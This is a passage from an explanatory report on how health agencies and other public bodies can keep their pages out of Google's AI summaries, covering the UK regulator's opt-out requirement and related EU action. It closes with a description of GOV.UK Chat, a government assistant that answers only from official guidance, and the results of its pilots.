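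Agencies can keep their pages out of Google's AI summaries without waiting for Google to adopt a rule of deference. Until 2026, a health agency that did this also lost some or all of the preview text under the page's ordinary search link, which helps readers decide whether to click. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains that its controls for featured snippets also applied to AI Overviews.

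In June 2026 Google began testing a separate setting in Search Console, its free service for website owners, that lets sites opt out of AI features in Search. Sites that opt out do not appear in those features or get visits from them, and Google promises not to use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search, according to its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Exclusion generally takes a few days, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, and no single control covers every use of a site's content.

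| Control | What it keeps content out of | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet controls | Featured snippets and AI Overviews | The ordinary link loses preview text |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training, and Gemini answers outside Search | The site can still appear in AI Overviews |
| Search Console setting | AI Overviews and AI Mode | The site loses its links there, and the Gemini app is not covered |
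| Noindex | Google Search as a whole | The page loses all its visits from Google Search |

The note on the Gemini app comes from 9to5Google. Sites that use the new setting to opt out may also disappear from the Top Stories news boxes inside AI Overviews. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* quotes one specialist who expects this, though Google has not confirmed it. The loss would matter to a health agency mainly during an outbreak.

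Google introduced the setting under pressure from the CMA, which in October 2025 had given the company "strategic market status" in search, a designation that lets the regulator impose rules of conduct. On June 3, 2026, the CMA required Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI without any penalty in ordinary results. The CMA calls the opt-out a world first. News companies dominated the consultation, but the decision defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so it also covers organizations as different in size as the NHS and a two-person charity. The requirement applies to searches by people in Britain.

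The decision includes two other requirements that could help public bodies more than the opt-out does. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach the source. It must also give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in the AI features. In June, Google launched reports that show how often a site appears in those features (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). An agency can't tell from these counts whether a summary repeated its advice correctly.

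Google objected to controls for individual pages, arguing that they would require constant and costly recrawling, give users an inconsistent experience, and might not fix systematic errors. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling would be necessary. It considered page-level control important for sites whose owners can accept withdrawing some pages but not others.

Most of the requirement came into force on December 3, 2026. Google has until March 3, 2027 to provide the controls for individual pages. It must report to the regulator on its compliance every six months for the first year. Outside Britain, Google decides whether to offer site owners the controls. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that Google plans to offer them worldwide. Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond the UK* says that some site owners in the United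 States and elsewhere have already seen them.

In December 2025 the European Commission opened a related competition investigation into whether Google pays publishers too little for content in its summaries or sets unfair conditions for keeping content out, the German broadcaster DW reported. There is no legal deadline for a decision, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*, and the case still appears to be open. Payment matters less to public bodies than to newspapers, because most agencies want people to use their advice for free. Neither the British requirement nor the European case sets a standard for the accuracy of health answers.

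### Why opting out may make the summary worse

If the NHS opted out, Google could still show a summary about head injuries, written from whatever pages remained. In the Northwestern audit, nine large institutional sites supplied 29% of the citations. If all nine opted out and nothing else changed, the share of the three large commercial sites would rise from 5.1% to about 7.2%, and smaller sites of very mixed quality would supply most of the other replacement citations.

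Opting out of AI summaries would not necessarily bring back the NHS's visitors. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, a visible summary roughly halved the clicks on the top ordinary result. The summary would still appear without the NHS in it, so most of that loss would probably remain. The NHS would also lose its links inside the summary, although few people click those.

The CMA does not require Google to remove content that its models absorbed before a publisher opted out. A model might therefore keep repeating an agency's old guidance without a link and without access to the page that would correct it. The agency would also lose the remedy that worked for the MS Society, which corrected a false summary by publishing a page that answered the exact question.

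If every major health body withdrew at once, Google might show fewer summaries, since its stated policy is to avoid them where good material is scarce. But Google would decide whether the remaining pages were good enough, and any reputable publisher that stayed would gain the citations the others had given up. News publishers told the CMA that they feel unable to opt out alone because the summaries are so prominent. A public body has another reason to stay, since its job is to get correct advice to people wherever they look.

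Page-level control seems clearly worthwhile for a narrower purpose, which is handling the old press releases and superseded guidance that governments keep online as a public record. From March 2027, a department should be able to keep such a page out of the summaries that British users see while leaving it in ordinary search. If somebody had known about the neglected GOV.UK page, this control could have stopped it from supplying an outdated fee.

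Agencies have more to gain from testing how AI systems present their current guidance. The Department for Education had not yet done this when it described its traffic in March 2026, but it expected such tests to become part of designing public services. A charity worker who commented on the department's account had run some informal tests. She found that AI answers about a new allowance confusingly mixed material from her charity's pages with snippets from elsewhere.

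### Assistants run by public bodies

A public body can also answer questions with its own AI system. Britain's Government Digital Service has built GOV.UK Chat, which uses retrieval-augmented generation like an AI Overview but draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the system combines several ways of deferring to that guidance. The system first filters and ranks pages to favor authoritative, current ones. It then sorts questions by type, so that it handles a greeting or a request for personal advice differently from a question about benefits. The model must base its answer on the pages it retrieves and cite them. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer or none.

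Two public pilots tested it with more than 10,000 people and 26,000 questions. According to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the failures were incomplete rather than false. GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer:

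0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79%

These figures can't be compared directly with the Northwestern scores for AI Overviews, which come from different questions and a different marking scheme. The Service says GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it gives no figures for those assistants. In a survey of app users, 73% found GOV.UK Chat useful, but there were apparently only 45 responses, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

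The pilots are the best evidence that a system restricted to official sources can work well. They don't show that the restriction alone was responsible, because the team also changed the models and how the system finds pages and handles unclear questions. Making answers accurate also made them slower. They took 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster ones. By May 2026 the Service was preparing to offer GOV.UK Chat to all GOV.UK app users and planned to test it on the website later in the year.

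American extension services have less in place. Weibe and colleagues describe the Extension Foundation's ExtensionBot and a related data platform, MERLIN, as early-stage models. In their survey of land-grant universities, only 17% of respondents reported that units collaborated on AI, and 27% did not know how their institution paid for its AI projects. An assistant for farmers would need steady funding because pesticide labels change and someone has to keep the underlying pages current. It would also need to know the user's location and ask for missing details such as altitude or soil type. GOV.UK Chat already asks clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, while an AI Overview normally answers straight away.

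A public assistant helps only the people who go to it. Most visits to GOV.UK begin at a search engine, where the AI Overview appears above the other results. Someone who types "how long to pressure can green beans" into Google may never learn that ExtensionBot exists.
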